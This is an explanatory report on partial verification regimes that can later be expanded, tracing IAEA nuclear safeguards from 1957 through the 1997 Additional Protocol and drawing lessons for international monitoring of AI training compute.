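# Partial verification and monitoring regimes that can later be expanded

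## What a partial monitoring regime is and how its scope can grow

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and let each side inspect the other's bases to check compliance. The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms records the tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and other heavy weapons that governments report importing and exporting each year, but it doesn't limit how many they can buy or sell.

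Governments often settle for reporting because they cannot agree on limits. They may not yet know which activity is dangerous, or they may distrust one another too much to let foreign inspectors into their factories. Sometimes they also include a legal way to tighten the arrangement later. Nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, started with small research reactors and grew to cover every nuclear facility in most countries. The yearly exchange of information under the biological weapons treaty started in the 1980s and never grew into inspections. The difference interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), where states are far from agreeing on limits but some monitoring may be possible.

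### Monitoring, verification and declarations

Monitoring means collecting information about an activity, whether or not any rule limits it. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party keeps a commitment. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* draws much the same line and places the judgment at the political level. Inspectors under the American-Soviet treaties could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because finding a violation might depend on information that could not be seen from the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* likewise treats verification as deciding whether a country's forces are within the bounds of an agreement. Other writers use "verification" for the whole process. In *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), verification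 includes gathering the information, and monitoring is one part of it. The narrower sense suits regimes like the arms register, which cover a lot of activity but impose very few commitments that could be verified.

A declaration is a party's own statement of its sites, materials or activities, which others can then check. It gives inspectors a list to compare with what they find, so they don't have to start with an open-ended search. The duty to declare is itself a commitment, so governments can verify declarations even where they have put no limit on the activity. The weakness is that a government can leave things off its list. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily show that it has something, but may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to show that it does not. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and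 Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that nuclear inspectors working under safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in each case the state gave up the weapons programme, or others discovered it, before it produced a weapon.

Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information, notice or visits that reduce suspicion without limiting capabilities. If a government tells its neighbour that 20,000 troops will hold an exercise near the border next month, the exercise still happens, but the neighbour is less likely to mistake it for an invasion. UNIDIR traces the term to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum that brought together states from both blocs. The forum later coined the term "confidence- and security-building measures" for a wider set that includes inspections and some constraints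 on military activity.

A partial regime is a monitoring arrangement designed to cover only some parties, sites, activities or methods of checking. These deliberate gaps distinguish it from a regime that is merely imperfect, as all regimes are. UNIDIR's handbook calls complete verifiability unachievable, and unnecessary because even a modest risk of discovery deters some cheating. The handbook's test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act.

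### Four dimensions of scope

The scope of a regime is what it covers, and it can grow in four dimensions.

- Parties: the states, or in domestic law the companies, that have duties under the regime. After the Soviet Union broke up, some of the American-Soviet treaty commissions took in its successor states.
- Objects: the sites, materials or activities that the regime covers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.
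- Intrusiveness: how closely the monitors may look. Early American-Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites, and later ones added visits to bases.
- Consequences: what follows when monitors find a problem. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the conference of member states must take especially grave cases to the United Nations, a step that the treaty on conventional forces in Europe does not mention.

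A regime can grow in one dimension without growing in the others. Nearly every state might join a regime that only requires them to submit a form once a year. A stricter rule sometimes needs less intrusive checking. When American and Soviet negotiators were discussing limits on intermediate-range missiles, they found that a total ban would be easier to verify than a small permitted number, because any missile spotted under a ban is a violation. According to UNIDIR's handbook, this pushed them towards a total ban.

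### Four legal routes to a wider scope

An expansion clause specifies who may widen a regime's scope, by what vote, and whether states must ratify the change. Some regimes have grown without one. The route to expansion determines how long the change takes and how many governments can stop it.

The quickest way to expand a regime's scope is usually to read its existing mandate more broadly. The governing body, typically a board or council of member states, decides that the text already permits a kind of inspection that inspectors have not been using. The IAEA's board did this in the early 1990s, after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. Such a decision can be made within months, and no parliament has to ratify it. But enough board members must agree with the new interpretation, and a state facing inspection can object that it never accepted this and refuse entry. The wording also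 limits how far the scope can grow. For example, a duty to declare nuclear material cannot reasonably be read to cover a workshop that makes machine parts and has never held uranium.

Some treaties let the governing body change a list, a threshold or a control by vote. Such a change takes roughly one meeting cycle plus a notice period. It needs a majority, often a large one, and can bind states that voted against it. Under the ozone treaty, for example, members can tighten controls on chemicals already listed over a minority's objection. States must weigh this when deciding whether to join, because ratifying the treaty means accepting that others may later outvote them. Negotiators therefore tend to limit the power to matters that look technical.

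If a treaty sets a timetable for expansion, its members have to consent only once. A duty begins or tightens on a set date unless somebody stops it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspections of a large class of ordinary chemical plants were due to start in the fourth year unless the members decided otherwise in the third. Opponents of expansion therefore have to assemble the votes to stop it. The drawback is that negotiators have to win agreement to the whole expansion at the start, with the knowledge they have on signing day. For a technology that changes every few months, a ten-year schedule is mostly guesswork. Timetables can also shrink a regime. UNIDIR notes that some monitoring provisions in the American-Soviet missile treaties had a limited life from the beginning.

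The slowest route is a new instrument, such as a protocol, that each state must sign and usually ratify. It can contain anything the parties will accept, including powers that the old text could not be interpreted to grant. It often takes years, and any state can decline, which leaves some states under the new rules and others under the old. Baker describes this split in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA can inspect suspect sites far more readily in states that have accepted an "Additional Protocol" than in those that have not. Negotiators can avoid this split by requiring certain states to ratify before the instrument binds anyone, but then if any one of those states refuses, the instrument binds nobody. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 listed states and is still not in force thirty years later.

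Governments can skip ratification by making a commitment "politically binding", a public promise that creates no legal duty. Ifft observes that such commitments are easier to negotiate and avoid a fight in parliament. People also tend to think that these commitments need less rigorous checking, which is awkward for an arrangement meant to build up checking over time.

An expansion clause postpones a decision but settles who will make it and how. A treaty that leaves difficult details for later without settling this does not have an expansion clause. UNIDIR warns that postponing details can help negotiators finish a treaty but then endanger its implementation.

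Baker makes the clearest case for starting with a partial regime, recommending that states build an incomplete verification system for AI, with legal authorities that would let them close its gaps quickly once there is political will. A small system sets precedents and lets governments learn, while the stakes are low, whether inspections leak secrets or disrupt work. Baker's main evidence is that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. This is a good reason to think that starting with a weak system doesn't rule out a strong one later, but it is much poorer evidence that weak regimes tend to become strong, because looking only at the successes leaves out regimes that stayed weak, such as the biological weapons exchange.

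### The transparency-security tradeoff

To prove that a building contains nothing forbidden, its owner has to let somebody look inside, and the visitor will see other things too. This creates a transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspection at a nuclear weapons base, which might show a rival what the host can do and where an attack would do the most damage. They also write that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would reveal information about his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him. An obstructive state may therefore be hiding a weapon or something else, and outsiders can't tell which from the obstruction alone.

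The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and what rivals already know. If rivals' satellites and spies have already seen everything an inspection would reveal, Harack and colleagues argue, the host loses no secrecy by allowing it. Companies have a similar worry, since an inspector checking a chemical plant for weapons production may learn how the firm makes its products.

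Negotiators have ways to reduce the problem. Under "managed access", the host may shroud equipment or switch off certain computers, and inspectors can enter only designated areas, which they sometimes choose at random. UNIDIR reported in 2003 that the chemical industry's early fears about inspections had not come true. The tradeoff remains, though, and it affects the intrusiveness dimension most. Because inspection rights are usually reciprocal, a government that wants to inspect its rival more closely must accept equally close inspection itself. A proposal to widen a regime can fail for that reason alone, even if every party would like to know more about the others.

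### What there is to monitor in AI

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data. This computation runs on specialised chips, which developers usually house by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections. The finished model also needs chips to answer users' requests, a stage called inference. Harack and colleagues estimate that the largest models of 2025 each required tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

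The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a duty applies. A developer planning this run would know in advance that it would cross a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knew the number and type of chips, and how long they ran, could work out roughly the same total without seeing the model.

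That is much of the appeal of monitoring computation, or "compute". AI also depends on data and algorithms, but people can easily copy both and carry them across a border unseen. Chips are harder to copy and smuggle because they are physical objects. MIRI, a research institute that thinks building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, says in the *Summary* of its work on verification that the supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow that it is easier to secure than the world's many data centres. Nuclear safeguards similarly follow uranium and plutonium because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. The parallel is incomplete, since inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while a chip in a warehouse gives off no comparable signal.

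A partial regime can also cover only large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out smaller users. It separates checks on the computing that a party declares from the search for undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centres. The search for hidden data centres resembles the long-standing problem of finding secret nuclear facilities.

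Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. MIRI calls it useful but imperfect. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, the run in the example above falls to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, though the model is no less capable. Developers can also spread training over several data centres so that no single one stands out. Baker suggests that the threshold should move as algorithms improve, to keep covering the same dangerous systems. A fixed threshold would let the regime's scope shrink, so somebody needs the power to change the threshold just to keep the scope the same.

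As of December 2026, no international agreement sets verified limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement concerns military use, and Bessent described no means of checking it. The same week, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue for two more years but no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The General Assembly will hold an informal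 meeting on AI on 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027, and the power to enforce any rules is among the questions still open (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, 2026).

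## Nuclear safeguards from 1957 to 1972: from small reactors to all peaceful nuclear material

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He wanted the agency to both spread and oversee the peaceful use of atomic energy. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) recounts that governments had already tried and failed to agree on international control after the Second World War. Countries that exported reactors and uranium instead had buyers promise peaceful use, and some sent inspectors to check. The IAEA opened in 1957 and gradually took over this work.

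Reactors run on uranium, some of which turns into plutonium during use. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and highly enriched uranium can also go into a bomb. A country that buys a reactor for research or electricity therefore gets part of what it needs for a weapon.

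### A broad mandate that depended on consent

Under Article III.A.5 of its Statute, the IAEA can safeguard materials and facilities that it supplies or helps to supply. It can also safeguard a deal between countries if they ask it to, or any of a country's nuclear activities if that country asks. In these cases, Article XII allows the agency to examine the design of a plant and demand operating records, and gives its inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If a country breaks its promise of peaceful use, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, must report this to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off assistance and call for the return of what the agency supplied.

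All these powers apply only to projects and arrangements that a country has accepted. A country that took no help from the agency and never asked for inspection had no obligations to the inspectors. But the mandate already covered "any" nuclear activity, so the agency could widen its checks without amending its founding treaty. An amendment would have needed a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where every member has a seat, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, whereas the Board can decide almost everything except the budget by a simple majority. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, whose work the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) discusses, writes that the founders neither foresaw nor ruled out a worldwide role for the agency in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

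The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Roehrlich's history. In 1959, the agency had improvised procedures for one Japanese research reactor, JRR-3, which ran on Canadian uranium that the agency had supplied.

### Four steps from small reactors to fuel plants

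The Board approved the first general safeguards system on 31 January 1961, and the agency published it as INFCIRC/26. The document, IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), covers reactors with a thermal output of less than 100 megawatts, the material they use and produce, and small research facilities. Its inspection table runs up to reactors that could make 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than enough for three bombs by the agency's later reckoning, and allows six routine inspections of them a year. The procedures covered only "first generation" material. This included plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor, but if that plutonium then fuelled another reactor, the procedures did not cover what the second reactor made.

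The same document also provided for the system's expansion. Procedures for other kinds of plant would follow once the need became evident, the Board could add to the list of principal nuclear facilities, and there would be a general review after two years. In 1962 the agency began to apply the system in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered.

On 26 February 1964 the Board removed the 100-megawatt limit. It had provisionally approved the change the previous June and sent it to the General Conference, which took note of it. IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) also extended the checks to every later generation of material derived from a large reactor's plutonium. If the table indicated more than twelve inspections a year for a reactor, inspectors could visit at any time.

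The general review led to a new system, INFCIRC/66, which replaced the separate rules for small and large reactors. The Board approved it provisionally on 25 February 1965 without dissent, as Willrich records, and put it into effect that September after the General Conference had noted it. It left room for annexes on other plants. The 1966 revision added reprocessing plants. The 1968 revision added fuel fabrication plants and conversion plants, which change the chemical form of nuclear material. Neither revision added an annex for enrichment.

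None of these decisions needed ratification, but they changed only the terms on which the agency would offer safeguards. Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), a provision binds a country only when that country signs an agreement that includes it, and older agreements keep their terms unless all the countries that signed them ask for the new ones.

Some powers became narrower in the process. Article XII of the Statute and the 1961 rules had the agency approve a plant's design. Under INFCIRC/66, the agency only reviews the design, and solely to make sure that safeguards will work at the plant.

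### Early objections and the Soviet change of policy

The Board's first provisional vote on the 1961 system, in April 1960, was 16 to none with five abstentions, according to a cable to the State Department (1960). *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), an instruction Washington sent to its embassies two months later, lists the abstainers as three Soviet-bloc members, India and Ceylon, and summarises their objections. Soviet-bloc delegates called the system onerous and scientifically doubtful, and discriminatory because it would apply only to countries that needed outside help. They wanted the agency to work out controls for each project separately. India argued along similar lines but said it would accept a system that applied equally to every country. It also saw no need for safeguards on natural uranium and equipment, which it regarded as ordinary articles of trade.

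In private, the Soviet official Vasily Emelyanov was more flexible. The British Embassy (1959) in Washington passed on a record of talks in New York in which he said that his country accepted control in principle. He thought that inspectors were needed only at plutonium separation and enrichment plants, since a country without a separation plant couldn't extract plutonium from its used fuel. This is a serious technical argument, and adopting it would have meant a much smaller regime with fewer burdens on buyers. But a country could stockpile used fuel for years without inspection and then build a separation plant.

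Suppliers put the most pressure on buyers to accept safeguards, but they also competed with one another for sales. In its covering note, the embassy warned that Britain could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless all the leading suppliers, including the Soviet Union, refrained from large exports without safeguards. India was about to invite bids for a power reactor, and a more lenient supplier could have won the contract. The Kennedy administration debated whether to force its customers to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones, but generally preferred to persuade them.

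In 1963 the Soviet Union began to support IAEA safeguards, and the rest of its bloc followed. The IAEA gives three probable reasons in its own short history. Relations with the West had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. China had become a harsh critic of the Soviet Union after receiving Soviet help towards its bomb. Above all, the Soviet government worried about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. These reasons have little to do with the wording of INFCIRC/26, which suggests that a better draft in 1960 would not have won Soviet votes. The change made it much harder for buyers to play one superpower off against the other, and the Board adopted the 1965 system without the split of five years earlier.

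India's complaint about discrimination was never met, and India has stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty ever since.

### How safeguards follow plutonium from one plant to another

Agreements based on INFCIRC/66 are called item-specific because they cover particular reactors, materials or other supplies rather than a country's whole nuclear industry. They also cover whatever these items produce.

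Suppose country A sells a power reactor to country B, and both ask the IAEA to safeguard it. The used fuel discharged each year contains 20 kilograms of plutonium. B has also built its own reprocessing plant, which no inspector has visited.

1. The 20 kilograms come under safeguards because a safeguarded reactor produced them. This is so even if B fuelled the reactor with its own uranium.
2. Before B can send the used fuel to its reprocessing plant, the agency must review the design of that plant.
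3. The agency can agree to confine its checks to the storage area until the fuel moves on for processing. More than five kilograms of safeguarded plutonium arrive each year, so the inspectors then have access at all times.
4. B wants to process other fuel, containing 30 kilograms of plutonium, from a reactor outside safeguards. If it cannot keep the two lots apart, the whole run comes under safeguards. Afterwards B and the agency pick out 20 kilograms, less agreed processing losses, to stay under safeguards.
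5. When those 20 kilograms have left, the inspectors leave too. B may do as it likes with the other 30 kilograms, as far as this agreement is concerned.
6. If B loads the safeguarded plutonium into a second reactor of its own, the new plutonium made there is covered as well. All of it is covered if the safeguarded material supplies at least 30% of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If the share is 20%, only 20% of the new plutonium is covered.

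B cannot avoid safeguards by sending the material abroad, because the agency must first be satisfied that comparable safeguards will apply there or that the material is going back to its supplier.

The rules thoroughly cover the imported reactor and everything derived from it, but they also allow B to legally run a second, uninspected plutonium programme in the same building. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes the early system as facility-oriented, with procedures written for each type of plant. An inspector could conclude that the safeguarded items were in peaceful use, but not that the country had no weapons programme.

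The commitment countries made was also open to dispute. They had promised not to use the items for "any military purpose", but in 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Later item-specific agreements explicitly ban nuclear explosive devices.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

Mexico was the first country to put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. It had signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and its agreement with the agency took effect in September 1968. The agency used INFCIRC/66 for this agreement, which shows that the Statute already permitted complete coverage and that only a lack of willing countries had prevented it.

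The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force on 5 March 1970, turned that choice into a duty. It allows five nuclear-armed states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, to keep their weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any, and under Article III must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards were the hardest part to negotiate, and the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 left Article III blank.

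The expansion therefore required a new treaty, which states had to ratify one by one, but no amendment to the Statute. The agency already had an inspectorate, with procedures for most types of plant and some years of experience. This partly supports the case for starting small. The Board's votes had prepared the agency to inspect a whole country, but they could not oblige any country to accept such inspections, which required a political bargain among governments about who could have nuclear weapons.

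The NPT is narrower than the Statute in one respect, because it forbids nuclear explosives but not every military use. A country may therefore take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, under an arrangement with the agency. Carlson and colleagues reported in 2020 that no country had yet used this provision.

### How comprehensive safeguards work

In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to every member of the agency, to work out what the new safeguards agreements should contain. Nearly 50 countries took part. The committee finished in March 1971 after 82 meetings, and the agency published the result in June 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The text is a template with no binding force of its own. Each country uses it to negotiate an agreement with the agency, now known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

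The method is close to bookkeeping. The country sets up a national system to measure and record its nuclear material, and sends the agency an initial report on all material that must be covered, whatever its origin. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Plants are divided into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure what goes in and out. The operator reports each change and periodically measures everything actually present.

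The difference between the records and that measurement is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, its books should show 105. If the operator finds 104.6 kilograms, 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference could come from plutonium stuck in pipes or imprecise scales rather than theft. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and samples, and judge whether ordinary error could explain the gap. They also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits.

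The stated aim of INFCIRC/153 is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it gives no figure for them. An advisory group later helped the agency set the amounts from which it could not rule out the making of one nuclear weapon: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). For less enriched uranium, the amount is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a country would have to enrich it further. Deadlines for detection are also longer for material that needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect missing separated plutonium within one month, plutonium in used fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

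If a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. Carlson and colleagues confirm that accounting alone could not detect the loss of 8 kilograms over a year at the largest reprocessing plants, so the agency and a group of member states had to develop additional methods for these plants.

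Routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", such as the input and output of a process, where measurements taken together should give a full picture of the material. The country and the agency list these points in a separate document for each plant.

### What states gave up and what they won

Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to keep any peaceful nuclear material outside the system. The IAEA also no longer had to catch a country diverting material before it could act. Its Board may report a country to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted to nuclear explosives. Because safeguards also aim to detect diversion for "purposes unknown", nobody has to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb.

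Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany and Japan, objected to these safeguards on commercial grounds. Their companies would have to open reactors and fuel plants to foreign inspectors, while American and British competitors would not. Inspections take time, and inspectors may learn trade secrets. Much of INFCIRC/153 is easiest to understand as a response to these objections.

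- **Access.** After the initial checks, routine inspectors can visit only the strategic points and the records. The Statute's phrase had been "all places and data".
- **Inspectors.** A country can reject any individual inspector whom the agency proposes, though the Board may step in if it keeps refusing.
- **Secrets.** The agency can ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must examine especially sensitive designs on the country's own premises if the country requests this.
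- **National systems.** Inspectors must make full use of the country's own accounts and avoid duplicating the work. This suited the members of Euratom, the European nuclear body, which had inspectors of its own.
- **Starting point.** Mines and ore-processing plants are outside the main procedures, which begin only when the material is pure enough for fuel or enrichment.

The countries also won a ceiling on inspection time. Each reactor adds at most one-sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days, to the country's annual total. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum in days is 30 × √E, where E measures the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger. For plutonium, E is the weight in kilograms, so a plant with 400 kilograms gets up to 600 inspector-days. The ceiling for such plants is never below 450 days. Above that level, quadrupling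 the plutonium only doubles the ceiling because of the square root. Under INFCIRC/66, by contrast, inspectors had access at all times to any reactor above a certain size.

So the regime came to cover far more, while routine inspection became less intrusive. This trade-off was probably necessary, because the industrial countries could do without the treaty more easily than it could succeed without them. It was also reasonable, assuming that a country that cheated would take material from a declared plant.

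The negotiators also limited how safeguards could expand later. The Statute lets the Board add new substances to its definitions of nuclear material by majority vote, but under INFCIRC/153 such an addition applies to a country only if that country accepts it. Any amendment to an agreement also needs the consent of both sides. The Board had extended its safeguards system four times in under eight years, which gave countries reason to want a veto over further extensions.

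The nuclear-armed states also made a concession. In December 1967, while the NPT was still being negotiated, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. The treaty's five nuclear-armed members all eventually signed "voluntary-offer" agreements. According to Carlson and colleagues, these were meant to give the agency experience at comparable plants and to let the nuclear-armed states feel some of the burden that others carried. But each of the five chooses which plants to offer and may withdraw them at any time. When the agency's budget is tight, inspections under these agreements have usually been cut first. The offers helped to answer the complaint about unfair competition and required very little of the nuclear-armed states.

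INFCIRC/153 also required the agency to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, including any the country has left off its list, but the agency's routine methods could not do this. Agency experts at the time recognised that a country might build a separate secret programme, but they believed that their inspectors had no means of detecting one and that no government would let them search its territory for hidden plants. They expected national intelligence services to notice such a programme and tell the agency, which could then request a special inspection beyond the agreed points, in consultation with the country. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme in 1991 showed how much the agency had relied on that expectation.

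## Nuclear safeguards after Iraq: what existing authority allowed and what needed a new protocol

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and put the IAEA in charge of checking that it did. The resolution gave inspectors far wider rights than a safeguards agreement does, and they soon found a large programme that routine inspections had missed for years. Some of the work had gone on at Al Tuwaitha, a research centre where inspectors had been visiting two reactors and a fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and run uranium enrichment equipment in other buildings there, which inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also built larger plants at sites it had never declared.

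Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material. But *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) shows that much of the programme fell outside Iraq's reporting duties. Iraq made more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at home, which was not yet pure enough for the accounting rules to apply. Several large plants were still under construction, and Iraq had no firm duty to declare them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It did not have to report the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they held no nuclear material. Foreign suppliers had no duty to tell the agency what equipment they had sold.

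Before the war, at least one government had suspected Al Tarmiya, the site of an Iraqi enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that inspectors could have followed up the lead without much stronger evidence, even if that government had told the agency.

### What the Board could do at once

Hans Blix, the agency's director general, sent the Board his first proposals within months. They relied on powers the agency already had, and the Board approved them in February 1992.

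The Board reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections, which are visits beyond the agreed strategic points, when its ordinary information is inadequate. But it added that such inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". It is unclear whether members expected few violations or wanted to keep the power as a last resort. Blix had also said that he would use intelligence supplied by governments. Some members objected, and the Board's decision didn't mention it. Germany and Belgium complained about the omission, and Germany insisted that Blix could use information from any source.

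The Board also changed the deadline for reporting new plants. Under the old rule, a country sent in the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and in practice some gave as little as 30 days' notice. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a country must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. This gives inspectors time to plan their checks, and a country can no longer excuse an undeclared, half-built plant by saying it was going to declare it later. Germany and others objected that it would be hard to tell so early which information was relevant, and India called the information trivial and expensive to collect. The deadline is in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document that accompanies each safeguards agreement. The Board could only call on each country to amend its own, but a country could usually agree through an exchange of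 letters rather than a vote in parliament.

A third proposal shrank as members debated it. The agency's Secretariat wanted countries to report exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and inspectors to check that the equipment was where it should be. By February 1993 this had become a voluntary scheme that covered trade in nuclear material and exports of equipment, with no routine checks. Members also argued over who could extend the equipment list, which came from a group of supplier countries. The United States wanted the suppliers' changes to take effect unless a government objected within six months. Developing countries, which had no say in the suppliers' group, successfully insisted that the Board approve each change.

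Environmental sampling was the most useful addition. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses single particles from it. Even a well-cleaned plant tends to keep traces that reveal what was processed there. The agency first used this method in Iraq. INFCIRC/153, the template for comprehensive agreements, allows "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible. The Secretariat read this as covering samples taken anywhere inspectors could already go, and the Board accepted this reading in 1995.

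### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Its government declared a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and told the agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium there, all in one run. Samples from the plant suggested several runs, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised structures nearby that looked like stores for radioactive waste. Analysing the waste would have helped show how much plutonium the plant had produced.

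North Korea refused access and called the buildings military sites. In early 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused again, the Board demanded access. North Korea then threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but could not force it to. Talks with the United States eventually produced a freeze on the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision.

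The agency had found the discrepancy, and its Board had backed both the use of foreign intelligence and the right to look at undeclared sites, but no inspector got into the waste stores. The power to demand a special inspection let the agency turn a suspicion into a formal breach of the agreement. That was useful, but access still depended on what other governments were prepared to do. The case was also unusually easy, because the suspicious buildings were close to plants the agency already inspected.

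South Africa, which had joined the NPT in 1991, let inspectors go wherever they asked. They found a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The agency eventually found no sign that the country's declaration of nuclear material was incomplete. The two cases suggested that inspectors could check for hidden activity if they had broad access, and that special inspections were a poor way to get it.

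### Programme 93+2: sorting the old powers from the new

In December 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a two-year study of stronger safeguards. It already had a long list of possible measures and needed to know which of them existing agreements allowed.

In February 1995 the Secretariat set out two ways to read the agency's authority under existing safeguards agreements. Under the first, the agency had a duty to verify that no material was missing from a country's declaration, so the agreements must also give it the means to do so. Under the second, that duty did not in itself confer any powers, and any specific power had to be explicit. Spain favoured the broader reading and suggested that the Board or the General Conference could declare how the text should be understood. Egypt wanted a restrictive one. The Secretariat advised caution, because a safeguards agreement has two parties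 and the agency could not interpret it alone.

In May 1995 the Secretariat divided the measures into Part 1, which it would carry out under existing agreements, and Part 2, for which it would seek new authority. The next month the Board took note of the plan for Part 1 and urged countries to cooperate. The table gives examples from a fuller list the Secretariat produced in 1996.

| Matter | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority |
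|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Places where inspectors already have access | Other locations |
| Unannounced visits | Routine inspections at strategic points | Other places on a nuclear site |
| Research | Work with nuclear material at declared locations | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material |
| Raw material | A general description of the country's fuel cycle | Location and output of uranium mines |
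| Equipment | Voluntary reports | Required reports on manufacture and trade |

Part 1 mostly let inspectors look more closely at places they already visited, while Part 2 covered most of what Iraq had been free to leave unreported. One would expect a generous but honest reading of INFCIRC/153 to authorize roughly Part 1 and no more, since much of Part 2 concerned places that held no nuclear material.

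### How Committee 24 negotiated the protocol

The Board set up Committee 24 to turn a Secretariat draft into a model protocol. The committee first met in July 1996 and finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. The work was quick for such a far-reaching text, mainly because governments had already spent five years arguing about its contents.

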